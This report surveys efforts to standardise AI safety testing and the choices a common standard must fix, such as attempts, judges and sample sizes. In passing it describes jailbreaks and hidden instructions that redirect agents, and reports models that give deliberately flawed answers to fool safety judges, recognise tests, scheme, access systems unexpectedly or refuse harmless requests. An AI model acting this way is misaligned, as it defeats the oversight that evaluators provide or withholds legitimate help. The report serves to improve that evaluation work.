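MLCommons, an industry and university consortium best known for benchmarks of how fast computers train AI models, also has a safety benchmark called AILuminate. It sets the hazards to test for, the test items and the scoring, so developers who run it have fewer choices to make than those who follow written guidance. Its use is voluntary.

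Members of the consortium described an early version of the benchmark in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, in April 2024. It tested chat assistants for English speakers in Western Europe and North America, because most of the existing material fitted that setting. It covered malicious users, vulnerable users such as children, and typical users. The prompts for each hazard also varied in what the user wanted. A user might announce a plan to make a bomb, ask how to make one, ask whether to make one, or ask for an excuse in case of getting caught. A model that refused only to give instructions could still fail by encouraging an undecided user.

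MLCommons planned to report results at three levels: an overall grade, a grade for each hazard, and details of the prompts and responses. Buyers can look below the overall grade, which helps with the problem in HELM Safety, where the average hides large differences on HarmBench. But a regulator or customer still has to decide which grade is good enough for a particular use.

AILuminate has since expanded beyond English text. It now covers 12 areas of harm in Chinese, French and English, including interactions that combine text with images, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. The programme reduces some of the fragmentation in testing, because one organisation maintains it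 across languages and for both text and images. But the Forum notes that multilingual benchmarks of this kind tend to focus on harms such as hate speech and child safety, and give little coverage to hacking or weapons.

MLCommons added a taxonomy of jailbreaks in February 2026. Shared names for attacks make it easier to notice when two laboratories have tested different kinds, which matters because some kinds are much stronger than others. In tests by Ma and colleagues, attacks that adapted to the model's answers worked far better than fixed templates. However, shared names alone do not standardize the attacker's effort. Two laboratories can both claim to have covered the whole taxonomy even if one tries each kind of attack once and the other tries each a hundred times.

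### A common procedure for automated tests

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together government institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises independent evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It recommends how to run and report an evaluation, and leaves evaluators to choose the hazards, test items and any pass mark.

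The guidance builds on a draft from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, had released the draft for public comment. The two documents are therefore closer to a single standard in development than to competing standards.

NAAIMES separates how a model produces its answers from how testers mark them. Testers should always mark every model's answers by the same criteria and with the same judge, but they need not always use the same prompts and settings. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, so testers who want to know the most each model can do should look for a good prompt for each one.

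That search can inflate a score, because some prompts do well on a particular set of questions by luck. NAAIMES therefore recommends splitting the items into three non-overlapping sets. Testers explore with two to five items, tune their prompts on 70–80% of the items, and report results only from the remaining 20–30%. On a benchmark of 200 items, that leaves 40 to 60 for the final score. If a model gets half of 50 items right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 63%, compared with about 43% to 57% for all 200. NAAIMES treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a tester with a large benchmark could keep more items for the final score.

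Under the guidance, evaluators should also report whether safeguards were on and how they combined the results of repeated attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed the state of their safeguards in the Gray Swan tests of hidden instructions, and their setups differed. Disclosure lets readers see the difference, but to remove it, the companies would have to agree on which safeguards to use or run the test with both setups.

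Evaluators should check an automated judge against human judgements on a representative sample, and NAAIMES suggests using worst-case statistics to assess risk. Ma and colleagues reported a worst-case safe rate but did not describe checking their automated judge, Qwen3Guard, against human judgements. The guidance would have improved their study, even though it does not cover adversarial tests.

The document mostly covers tests of capabilities. It excludes adversarial tests of safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how models tend to behave, human uplift studies, and even automated refusal tests. In effect, the network has standardised marking and record-keeping for one kind of test before turning to the kinds that would have been most relevant to the 2026 incidents.

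The network's next guidance will give particular attention to agents, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which coordinates the network. Members agreed in February 2026 that evaluators should test whole systems, but AISI reported that they had not settled how to do so. In July, individual institutes published answers to some of the open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about building realistic test environments. Canada's argued for being open about methods but keeping dangerous test items secret. France's advised evaluators with few resources to start with light tests and to work out beforehand which results would change a decision.

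A standard for agents would also need to address how much computing power an agent may use during a test. AISI found that raising the usual limits changes an agent's measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. Two institutes with different limits could therefore reach different conclusions about the same agent, even if they used the same tasks and judge.

### Joint tests

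Joint tests can show whether a common procedure works in practice. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led one with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and tested models' safeguards in five categories of harm. The Frontier Model Forum reports that safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest, especially in languages other than English.

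The joint test also found that automated judges disagreed materially with human experts in several languages, with the largest gaps in Japanese and Telugu. Such disagreement can distort or even reverse a comparison between languages. Suppose that 10% of a model's responses are harmful in both English and Telugu, and that a judge detects 90% of the harmful responses in English but only 50% in Telugu. The measured attack success rate would be 9% in English and 5% in Telugu, so the model would look safer in Telugu even though it was equally unsafe in both. Under a multilingual standard, testers therefore have to check the common judge in each language.

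Some harms have no English equivalent, so translated English prompts would miss them. Singapore's IMDA, a government agency, brought together more than 350 people from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in regional languages. They got language models to produce more than 1,000. This was a good way to find such failures, but the count doesn't measure how often models produce stereotypes, and a larger group or a longer event would probably have found more.

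The network's members have also tested agents together. NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) covers an exercise led by the UK, Singapore and Japan on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Different specialists usually work on these three problems, so the exercise crossed one of the field's divisions. A year later, members still left agents out of their first guidance, which suggests that running a test together is easier than agreeing on a method for others to use.

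Some joint tests involve only two institutes. The UK and US institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release in 2024, and AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026. Such a test can give governments one agreed result. It would be more useful for writing a standard if each institute first tested the model separately, because comparing their results would show how much the choice of method matters.

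### Severe risks across languages

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has standardised mostly terminology. Its taxonomy gives developers common names for benchmarks, red teaming and controlled human studies. Its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how companies test for capabilities that could threaten public safety, such as help with weapons, advanced hacking and some kinds of autonomous behaviour.

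Developers' own policies have converged to a similar degree. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 companies with published policies, and every policy in METR's original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds. But companies can all use thresholds without agreeing on where to set them or which tests to use, so two companies with a biological-weapons threshold could reach different verdicts on equally capable models.

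The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief on multilingual tests goes further in combining separate kinds of testing, recommending that multilingual tests also include images and sound. A tester might, for example, use a photograph of laboratory notes or of a computer network diagram in the language being tested. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and tests for severe risks are especially concentrated in English.

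It also recommends testing combinations of language, cultural context, and the user's fluency or expertise. An attacker can mix languages in one prompt, write a language in an unusual script, or hide instructions in a foreign-language web page that an agent reads. Testing each language with one fluent speaker would miss many of these attacks.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten languages, two cultural settings, two levels of fluency and three input formats make 120 conditions. Testing 100 requests in each takes 12,000 runs, before any repeats. The Forum proposes dividing languages into tiers, with full tests for the highest priorities, basic tests for others, and a minimum level of safety for languages with little training data. It advises wider coverage for jailbreaks, because an attacker can use a language that few customers speak.

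Uplift has to be measured separately in each language. The risk a model adds depends on what a person could have found without it, so a test in Tamil should compare the model with a Tamil web search. If that search turns up less than an English one, the same answer from the model could add more risk in Tamil. It could add less risk than in English where the relevant technical knowledge is mainly available in the local language.

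The brief also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because a failure in another language may come from the model, a filter, or both. A developer that tested only the product would not know which to repair. Results should be broken down by language, harm and method of attack instead of combined into one score.

The brief includes no test items, and nobody has to follow it. Building these items would require people who know both the language and the hazard, and few people do. Export controls may limit who can see the material, and every translator or annotation service adds another chance of a leak. Laboratories in different countries might therefore be unable to run identical tests, even if they agreed completely on the method.

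### Safeguards against biological misuse

A proposal for biology connects tests that developers usually run separately. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report published by the research organisation GovAI, starts from the observation that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. It makes seven recommendations. They would have developers:

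- report how safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, how easily attackers can get past them, and how the model performs when they do;
- report separately on each major version of a product, because the same model may have different safeguards for different customers;
- state how safeguards will strengthen as a model becomes more useful for biological misuse, and how new findings will change the assessment;
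- give vetted researchers access to models with fewer restrictions, and oversee that access more closely.

The shared benchmarks would also include harmless requests, to measure how often safeguards block legitimate work. A standard that counted only blocked harmful requests would reward models like Kimi K2.6, which refused most of the harmless requests on *RefusalBench*.

Separate reports for each product version would also help with pairs like Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards, because a single result would apply to at most one of them.

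Most current tests examine safeguards in the model, but access controls and monitoring after release also matter. The report outlines questions for assessing all these layers and sketches how the answers could combine into "safeguard levels" suited to different attackers. Combining the answers is difficult because the layers may fail on the same requests. Suppose a model refuses 80% of dangerous requests, a filter catches 90%, and monitoring stops half in time. If the three failed independently, 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%, of requests would succeed. But a disguise that gets past the model may also get past the filter and the monitoring, in which case as many as 10% could succeed. Testers would have to attack the layers together to measure the actual rate.

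The proposal covers both model testing and system testing, but only for biological risk. It is still a proposal, and the framework for the full set of safeguards is preliminary. GovAI publishes such reports as their authors' views, without formal peer review. The same structure could apply to hacking or fraud, though monitoring might work very differently there.

### Legal duties and government pledges

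Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Developers must also run and document adversarial tests. These models are broadly the most capable ones, whose failures could affect society at large.

The Act does not contain those protocols. Until a European harmonised standard exists, developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice or in another adequate way. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers must meet the underlying duty whether or not they use it.

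NAAIMES notes that an appendix to the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result reflects what the test was supposed to measure, not a fault in the test. External validity means that the result carries over to real conditions, and reproducibility means that others can obtain it again. Good tests of any kind should have all three, so the requirement applies across modalities and threat models. But it does not make scores comparable, because two developers could meet it with different requests, attacks and judges.

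Other governments are further from binding rules on testing. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would legislate mandatory standards for the most advanced AI companies, including independent evaluation and a new regulator. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, notes that the announcement included no draft legislation or thresholds for deciding which models the standards would cover.

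The UK's AISI published the statement *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October 2026. It sets out the technical practices the institute thinks developers most urgently need, and how it will work with industry and others to develop them. The UK and Canada have agreed to develop interoperable security standards and explore coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026).

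AISI depends on voluntary agreements for access to models before release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes the UK's AI minister confirming that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In September, however, AISI had written that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. A common procedure cannot produce comparable results if some testers do not have access to the model.

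Six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, have backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which includes a promise to develop and follow common technical standards but does not specify an evaluation method. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the US, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

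The other pledge is the White House's voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December 2026, each company agreed to have an in-house team and an outside auditor checking the safety of its models by the end of the month. By then the companies must also announce how their internal controls will monitor alignment, including whether models access other systems in unexpected ways, the kind of behaviour seen in the 2026 incidents. They also promised to have "minimum internal standards" in place by 31 January 2027, but each company could meet that deadline with a different standard.

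### The developers' planned standards body

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported in September that the three companies hoped to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that OpenAI has confirmed it is working with the other two on the idea. The plan grew out of a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release and be funded mostly by industry.

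*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the planned body, whose name is tentative, as a counterpart to FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

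The working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an account of the same reporting in the Chinese financial press. Meta and many developers of open models were expected to fall outside the first round of assessments. If they do, a buyer might be able to compare Claude with Gemini but not either one with an open model.

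The companies may also need permission to cooperate. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive asked for a narrow exemption from competition law, and the head of the US Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests.

### Where the efforts overlap

The table sets out what each of the main efforts fixes, and for which tests.

| Effort | What it fixes | What it covers | Status |
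|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Hazards, test items and scoring | 12 areas of harm, in text and images | Voluntary |
| NAAIMES guidance | Procedure and reporting | Automated tests, mostly of capabilities | Voluntary |
| Frontier Model Forum's multilingual brief | Recommended practices | Severe risks across languages and modalities | Voluntary |
| GovAI report | Proposed reporting and safeguard levels | Biological misuse, from the model to monitoring | Proposal |
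| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A duty to test, and the qualities of a good test | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Act binding, Code voluntary |
| White House accord | Deadlines for controls and auditors | Six companies | Voluntary |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Testing, incident reports and auditors | Undecided | Planned |

The efforts that combine the most test conditions are the least ready to use. The Forum's brief and the GovAI report cross several divisions in safety testing, but neither provides a finished test. AILuminate is a finished test, but it mainly covers everyday harms. The most detailed procedure, from NAAIMES, excludes attackers and agents. On balance, these efforts are standardising the parts of testing separately.

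They agree more on how to report results. NAAIMES and the Forum both want testers to check automated judges against human ratings, and the Forum and GovAI both want results broken down by type of harm. A laboratory could adopt these rules for text, images and agents without waiting for a single large test.

A tester might want to know whether an assistant will obey a malicious instruction hidden in a screenshot of a Hindi e-mail. The Forum's brief identifies this kind of attack and recommends that native speakers design the test. Hindi coverage is planned for AILuminate, and the NAAIMES guidance explains how to check the judge and keep records, though it leaves out adversarial tests and agents. If the assistant runs on a model covered by Article 55, the model's developer must by law conduct adversarial tests with standardised protocols. The tester would still have to choose the number of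 attempts, the computing limit and the definition of success, and a colleague at another institute could reasonably choose differently.

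## What a common standard would have to specify

Before anyone runs a test, a common standard would have to settle choices such as how many attempts to allow. Otherwise, two institutes could run the same test on the same assistant, allow different numbers of attempts, and publish scores that nobody can compare. Some choices, such as how to treat harms that differ between cultures, have no fully satisfactory answer.

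### The claim, the version and the attacker

A common standard would first have to specify what claim a test result should support. The developer of the text-and-image assistant imagined earlier might want to claim that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts by a novice get harmful help, or only that the assistant is safer than last year's version. The first claim takes thousands of trials to support. The second takes fewer if the improvement is large, but the developer has to test both versions in the same way. If the standard doesn't specify the claim, one laboratory may report an upper limit on how often the assistant gives harmful help and another may report an improvement over an older version, and a buyer can't tell from these results which product is safer.

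A common standard would have to identify the tested system by more than its product name, because developers update products without renaming them. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the access point and date, a checksum of the model's weights (a short code that changes if the weights do), the settings for generating responses, and the exact system prompt, which is the developer's standing instruction to the model. For an assistant that uses tools, testers should also list its filters, tools and permissions. Without these details, readers can't tell whether two scores for the same product came from the same system.

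A standard also has to specify when in a model's development to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Apollo is working to become an embedded evaluator, an outside tester with the same access as an employee, so it stands to gain if developers accept this argument. OpenAI's account supports the argument, though, since most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release. If the standard leaves the timing open, a developer that tests only at release will appear to have the same coverage as one that also tests before internal use.

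The standard would define the threat model by specifying the attacker's access, the number of attempts, the time and computing power allowed, and what counts as success. Otherwise, a laboratory that allows one attempt and a laboratory that allows 30 will both report an "attack success rate", although the two rates are not comparable.

A common standard would also have to specify which attacks testers use, and a high success rate is a poor reason to choose one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that an attack's value as evidence depends on the gap between its success rates on unsafe and safe models. If an attack works 90% of the time on both, its result doesn't help distinguish them. If it works 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% on a safe one, a single failed attack is strong evidence of safety. That evidence is about as strong as 4,400 benchmark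 prompts without a failure, when the unsafe model fails on one prompt in 1,000 and the safe model on one in 2,000. Kaur's rates are illustrative, but testers could estimate real ones by trying each attack on versions of a model with and without its safety training.

### Covering 72 combinations with 12

The standard would also list the conditions to test and require testers to publish a table showing which of them they tested and which they did not. Otherwise, two laboratories could both claim to have tested "multimodal safety" when one had tested photographs in English and the other had tested drawings in Hindi.

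Suppose the assistant's testers choose four input and output settings, three threat models, three languages and two conversation lengths, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. The threat models are a novice who copies known attacks, a skilled attacker, and an outsider who hides instructions in content that the assistant reads. If the testers run 100 requests with each of 30 attacks in every combination, the full test takes 216,000 runs. Testing for harm without an attacker would need a separate set of ordinary tasks.

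Software engineers handle this problem with pairwise testing, which covers every pair of conditions at least once without covering every full combination. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a NIST guide, gives the example of a program that has to work on 72 combinations of operating system, browser, processor and other components. Ten tests are enough to cover every pair. Engineers call such a set of tests a covering array.

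The assistant needs 12 tests. To build the array, testers start with the two conditions that have the most options, the setting (four) and the threat model (three). These form 12 pairs, and each pair needs its own test, so no smaller array is possible. The testers then assign a language to each pair, shifting the order of the languages by one place in each row so that every language appears in every row and column. Finally, they alternate short and long conversations like the colours on a chessboard, and check that each language occurs with both lengths.

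| Setting | Novice | Skilled attacker | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text | English, 1 turn | Hindi, 8 turns | Japanese, 1 turn |
| Text and image to text | Hindi, 8 turns | Japanese, 1 turn | English, 8 turns |
| Text to picture | Japanese, 1 turn | English, 8 turns | Hindi, 1 turn |
| Text to action | English, 8 turns | Hindi, 1 turn | Japanese, 8 turns |

Each cell covers six pairs. The top-left cell, for example, covers a novice writing in English, a novice in a one-turn conversation, and four other pairs. The number of runs falls from 216,000 to 36,000. Testers also prepare only 1,200 versions of their requests instead of 7,200, which may save more money than doing fewer runs, since people have to check the translations and pictures.

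### What pairwise testing can miss

Pairwise testing works well if one or two conditions are enough to trigger most failures, as is the case in ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) report that testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in 109 recalls of medical devices. (Another 233 recalls had too little detail to tell.) In early versions of a web browser and a web server, more than 70% of recorded failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. Pairwise testing did less well on a NASA spacecraft's planning software, where it found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of others.

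The 2010 guide warns that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends covering every set of four to six conditions when engineers need very strong assurance. Some testers of language models already use such designs. *STELLAR* (2026), a method for finding failures in language-model applications, uses a four-way design as a baseline in its safety tests. The assistant in the example has only four conditions, so a four-way design would be the full set of 72.

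The 12 combinations cover 48 of the 102 possible sets of three conditions. For example, they do not include a skilled attacker asking for a picture in Hindi, so testers would miss a weakness that appears only when all three conditions are combined. Covering every set of three takes 36 combinations, or 108,000 runs, half as many as the full test.

AI models may also fail in less orderly ways than ordinary software. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested four models on 1,500 questions about images, using 400 combinations of changes to the images, such as blur, and to the questions, such as typing errors. Of the questions that the two Qwen models answered correctly under each change alone, they got 26–29% wrong under at least one combination. A pairwise design of 25 combinations found 53–57% of the vulnerable questions, while trying 25 combinations in an order learned from other models' failures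 found about 80%.

The study measured whether answers were correct, not whether they were safe. It was also a hard case for pairwise testing because each change had both a type and a strength. A failure that depended on one exact image change and one exact text change therefore needed four conditions. Even so, the result is a reason to treat the 12 combinations as a minimum.

A standard could fix the 12 combinations and reserve part of the budget for others that each laboratory chooses based on earlier failures or red teaming. Scores from the fixed part would be comparable, and the rest of the testing could vary to find new problems. This split helps to answer the objection that varied methods catch different faults, so laboratories that all follow one standard will all miss the same ones. The objection would still hold only if laboratories stopped testing once they had met the minimum, which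 is a real danger when testing is expensive.

Pairwise designs are better for finding failures than for explaining them. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that earlier uses of these designs in AI testing aimed at coverage, not at predicting how conditions interact. In the table, three of the four English combinations have eight turns, while three of the four Japanese ones have a single turn. If long conversations weaken safeguards, as the *SafeMT* results suggest, the assistant would look less safe in English than in Japanese even if language made no difference. To compare languages, testers need to hold the other conditions fixed.

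Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo caution that the method may be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events. This is a problem for testing conversations, because an attacker's third message depends on the assistant's second reply. An evaluator who tests two conversation lengths learns little about the many orders in which a conversation can unfold.

### Shared targets and local harms

Each of the 100 requests needs a version for every combination, and all versions must lead to the same harmful result, as they do in UniSAFE. Without this requirement, a laboratory could use fraud for its text tests and violence for its picture tests, and nobody could tell whether a difference in scores came from the modality or the harm.

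The standard also needs a definition of harm for each target. Of the 210 benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 79 (38%) base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Two laboratories that define harm differently could give the same response opposite marks.

The objection that harm depends on context and culture is weak for weapon instructions but strong for insults. Yu and colleagues argue that when demographic groups consistently disagree about how harmful a scenario is, testers should treat the disagreement as information instead of averaging it away. A standard could require testers to recruit raters from the groups concerned and report each group's ratings separately.

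For harms like harassment, people who know the culture would also have to choose the targets. The standard could specify how they do this, including how many people take part and how they settle disagreements. But a 10% attack success rate on insults chosen in India would measure different harms from a 10% rate on insults chosen in Japan, so this objection still applies to any comparison between the two.

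### Checking the judge

With 36,000 responses to mark, testers will leave most of them to a judge model. Software testers face a similar difficulty, which Kuhn, Kacker and Lei call the oracle problem. A thousand test inputs are of little use to someone who doesn't know the correct outputs.

A judge's errors can be corrected if testers know how common they are. Suppose the judge catches a share *s* of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones. If the true harmful rate is *r*, the judge will report a rate of *m* = *sr* + *f*(1 − *r*). Rearranging gives

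*r* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For example, suppose the judge flags 12% of the assistant's texts as harmful in both English and Hindi, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts in each language. If it catches 90% of harmful texts in English but only 60% in Hindi, the true rate of harmful texts is about 8% in English (0.07/0.85) and about 13% in Hindi (0.07/0.55).

To find these error rates, testers have to compare the judge's labels with human labels in every setting and language. Each pairing of a setting with a language appears exactly once among the 12 combinations, so checking 200 responses in each would take 2,400 human labels. A random 200 might contain very few harmful responses, so testers should sample separately from the responses the judge flagged and those it passed, then adjust for the different sampling rates when estimating the error rates.

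A small check gives only a rough estimate of how often a judge agrees with experts. In their test of responses to teenagers, Yu and colleagues found that the judge agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 items, with a 95% interval of about 59% to 88%. They acknowledge the small sample and present the test as a proof of concept. A score used to approve a product would need a much larger check.

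A judge can also fail on a kind of response that the check did not include. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found that some models answer harmful requests with convincing but deliberately flawed responses, which fooled every judge in the study that relied on the output alone. For technical subjects, the people who check the judge need enough expertise to know whether the instructions in a response would work.

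If a standard does not specify a judge, laboratories can get different scores from identical responses. Requiring a single judge would prevent that, but its mistakes would then affect every laboratory's scores. A reasonable compromise is to let laboratories choose their judges and require them to publish each judge's version, instructions, and false positive and false negative rates. Other researchers could then correct the scores for the judges' errors before comparing them.

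### How many trials are enough

A system can pass every trial in a test and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is approximately 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. No failures in 100 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. To support a limit of one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Kaur calculates that a limit of 1% requires 299 such trials, and credits the underlying mathematics to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

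Each combination in the example has 3,000 runs, but they aren't independent, because they consist of 30 attacks on each of the same 100 requests, and a model that resists one attack on a request is more likely to resist another. Independent runs would be just enough to support the developer's claim of fewer than one in 1,000. If results for the same request have a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.1), or about 770 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 0.4%. For the worst-case safe rate, each request counts as one trial, so there are 100 trials and the limit is 3%. The standard would have to fix the number of different requests as well as the number of runs, because otherwise a laboratory with 100 requests could claim the same precision as one with 3,000.

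Comparing two models requires a separate sample size calculation. Testers need about 550 independent requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attack success rates of 12% and 18%.

Some harms are too rare for any affordable benchmark to measure. Kaur considers a test meant to distinguish a model with a certain failure rate from one that fails half as often. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot halve the odds that the tested model is the worse one. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons risk is this rare, since nobody has measured the rates well. But if one is, developers would need other kinds of evidence to support a claim that their model is safe.

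The same calculations are encouraging for common harms. At a failure rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. But the prompts also have to represent the requests that the claim covers, and adding more unrepresentative ones will not help.

### Combining scores and grading severity

Suppose one assistant has an attack success rate of 5% in all 12 combinations. Another has a rate of zero in 11 combinations and 60% in the twelfth, where a skilled attacker uses Hindi to make it take actions. Both average 5%. A rule that scores each assistant on its worst combination would favour the first, while a company that serves only English speakers might reasonably prefer the second. If the standard doesn't specify how to combine the results, a developer can calculate several overall scores and publish the most flattering.

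The standard should require a score for every combination and set one rule for calculating any overall score. Weighting by real use would suit some buyers, but the weights would differ between them. Over-refusal needs a separate score because the statistical studies found that it tends to move in the opposite direction from refusal of harmful requests.

Yu and colleagues warn that strong benchmark results can create a false sense of security. A single score makes this worse because it leaves out the 60 combinations that nobody tested. A standard can forbid developers from advertising an overall score without the coverage table, and it can set a minimum for each combination so that good results in one cannot make up for bad results in another. Buyers and journalists could still average the published numbers themselves. Publishing the empty cells would not prevent this, but it would make the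 mistake easier to notice.

Severity raises a similar problem. Yu and colleagues point to scales that other fields have adopted, such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for security flaws and the Abbreviated Injury Scale in trauma medicine. A scale for AI harm would have to define each grade and specify how much worse it is than the one below.

The weight given to each grade of failure can change which model looks safer. In their mental-health test, Yu and colleagues used expert judgement to convert grades of 0, 1, 2 and 3 into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Suppose one model has 12 failures at grade 1 and another has two at grade 3. With these weights, the totals are 1.2 and 2.0, so the second model looks worse. With equal steps between the grades, the totals are 4.0 and 2.0, so the first looks worse. Neither set of weights is simply correct, so testers should publish the number of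 failures at each grade alongside any total.

### Replacing test items

Fixed tests end up in training data, and Chowdhury and Kumar's *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* argues that a leaked benchmark becomes meaningless. A common standard would make this problem more serious, because a developer that trained on one set of items would improve its score everywhere the standard was used.

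The usual remedy is to keep the items private and replace them regularly. Yu and colleagues describe benchmarks that draw new material from current news and forums, and others that repeat human evaluations every two months. But new items may be easier or harder than the old ones. If the standard doesn't specify how to link the two sets, a score from 2027 will not be comparable with a score from 2026.

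Testers can link an old and a new set of test items by running an old model on both. Suppose last year's assistant has an attack success rate of 12% on the old items and 16% on the new ones, and this year's assistant has a rate of 14% on the new ones. This year's assistant looks worse than last year's published score of 12%, but it does better than last year's assistant on the same items. For testers to run this comparison, the standard would need to require developers to keep old models accessible to them. Testers could also keep a third of the items from one year to the next and use item response theory to put both sets on one scale.

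The overlap would also help detect training on the test. If a new model does far better on the retained items than on fresh ones of similar difficulty, it was probably trained on the retained ones. Renewal therefore answers most of this objection, but it requires writing, translating and checking new items every year.

### What testers should disclose

A standard has to specify which runs testers report. Suppose a model's true attack success rate is 12%, and its developer runs a test of 100 requests five times, with different requests each time. The best of the five results will average about 8%. A developer that publishes only its best run will look safer than an equally safe competitor that publishes its first. Registering the number of runs in advance would prevent this, and testers should report any runs they discarded and why.

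Readers also need to know who did the testing. NPR reports that outside evaluators have no uniform rules, less power than the companies they assess, and possible conflicts of interest. Testers could disclose who paid them, what access they had, and whether the developer could block publication. Without these disclosures, a buyer would give the same weight to a test with full access to the system as to one where the developer chose what the testers could see.

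Testers can disclose all this while keeping dangerous questions private. The objection that models may recognise tests is harder to answer. Apollo Research lists this among the limits of testing a model shortly before release, and a common standard could make it worse, because tests that follow the same format are easier to recognise. Testers can vary surface details, such as names, file layouts and the style of the requests, without changing the target or scoring. They can also report how often the model's written reasoning mentions a test, and give separate results for those runs. But no standard can fully answer this objection, because a model could recognise a test without writing that down.

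### Standardising the procedure or the items

Laboratories could use entirely different questions and still agree on most of these choices, with shared rules for counting attempts, checking judges, choosing sample sizes and publishing empty cells. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes a workshop where many speakers called for more standardised evaluation processes and shared terms.

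A shared procedure makes each result easier to interpret, but two laboratories' scores are not directly comparable if one used harder requests. To rank models from different laboratories, testers need common items or a way to link separate sets, such as running one reference model on both. However, models can train on common items or learn to recognise them, and the items can be easier in one culture than another. The case for standardising procedure is therefore stronger than the case for standardising items.

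One worry is that early standards will lock in poor measures. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* covers a July 2025 report by the UK's AISI on tests of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers or users. AISI found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions. If a standard had adopted the scenarios from these tests, laboratories might have kept using them long after researchers had found the faults. A rule that every test needs a hypothesis and a control condition would have excluded the weakest tests.

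A standard's procedures can also be poor. The evidence for pairwise testing comes mostly from ordinary software, and Wan and Wang's results suggest that the method may work less well on AI models. A standard could reduce this risk by setting an expiry date for each rule and requiring some laboratories to occasionally run all 72 combinations to measure what the 12 had missed.

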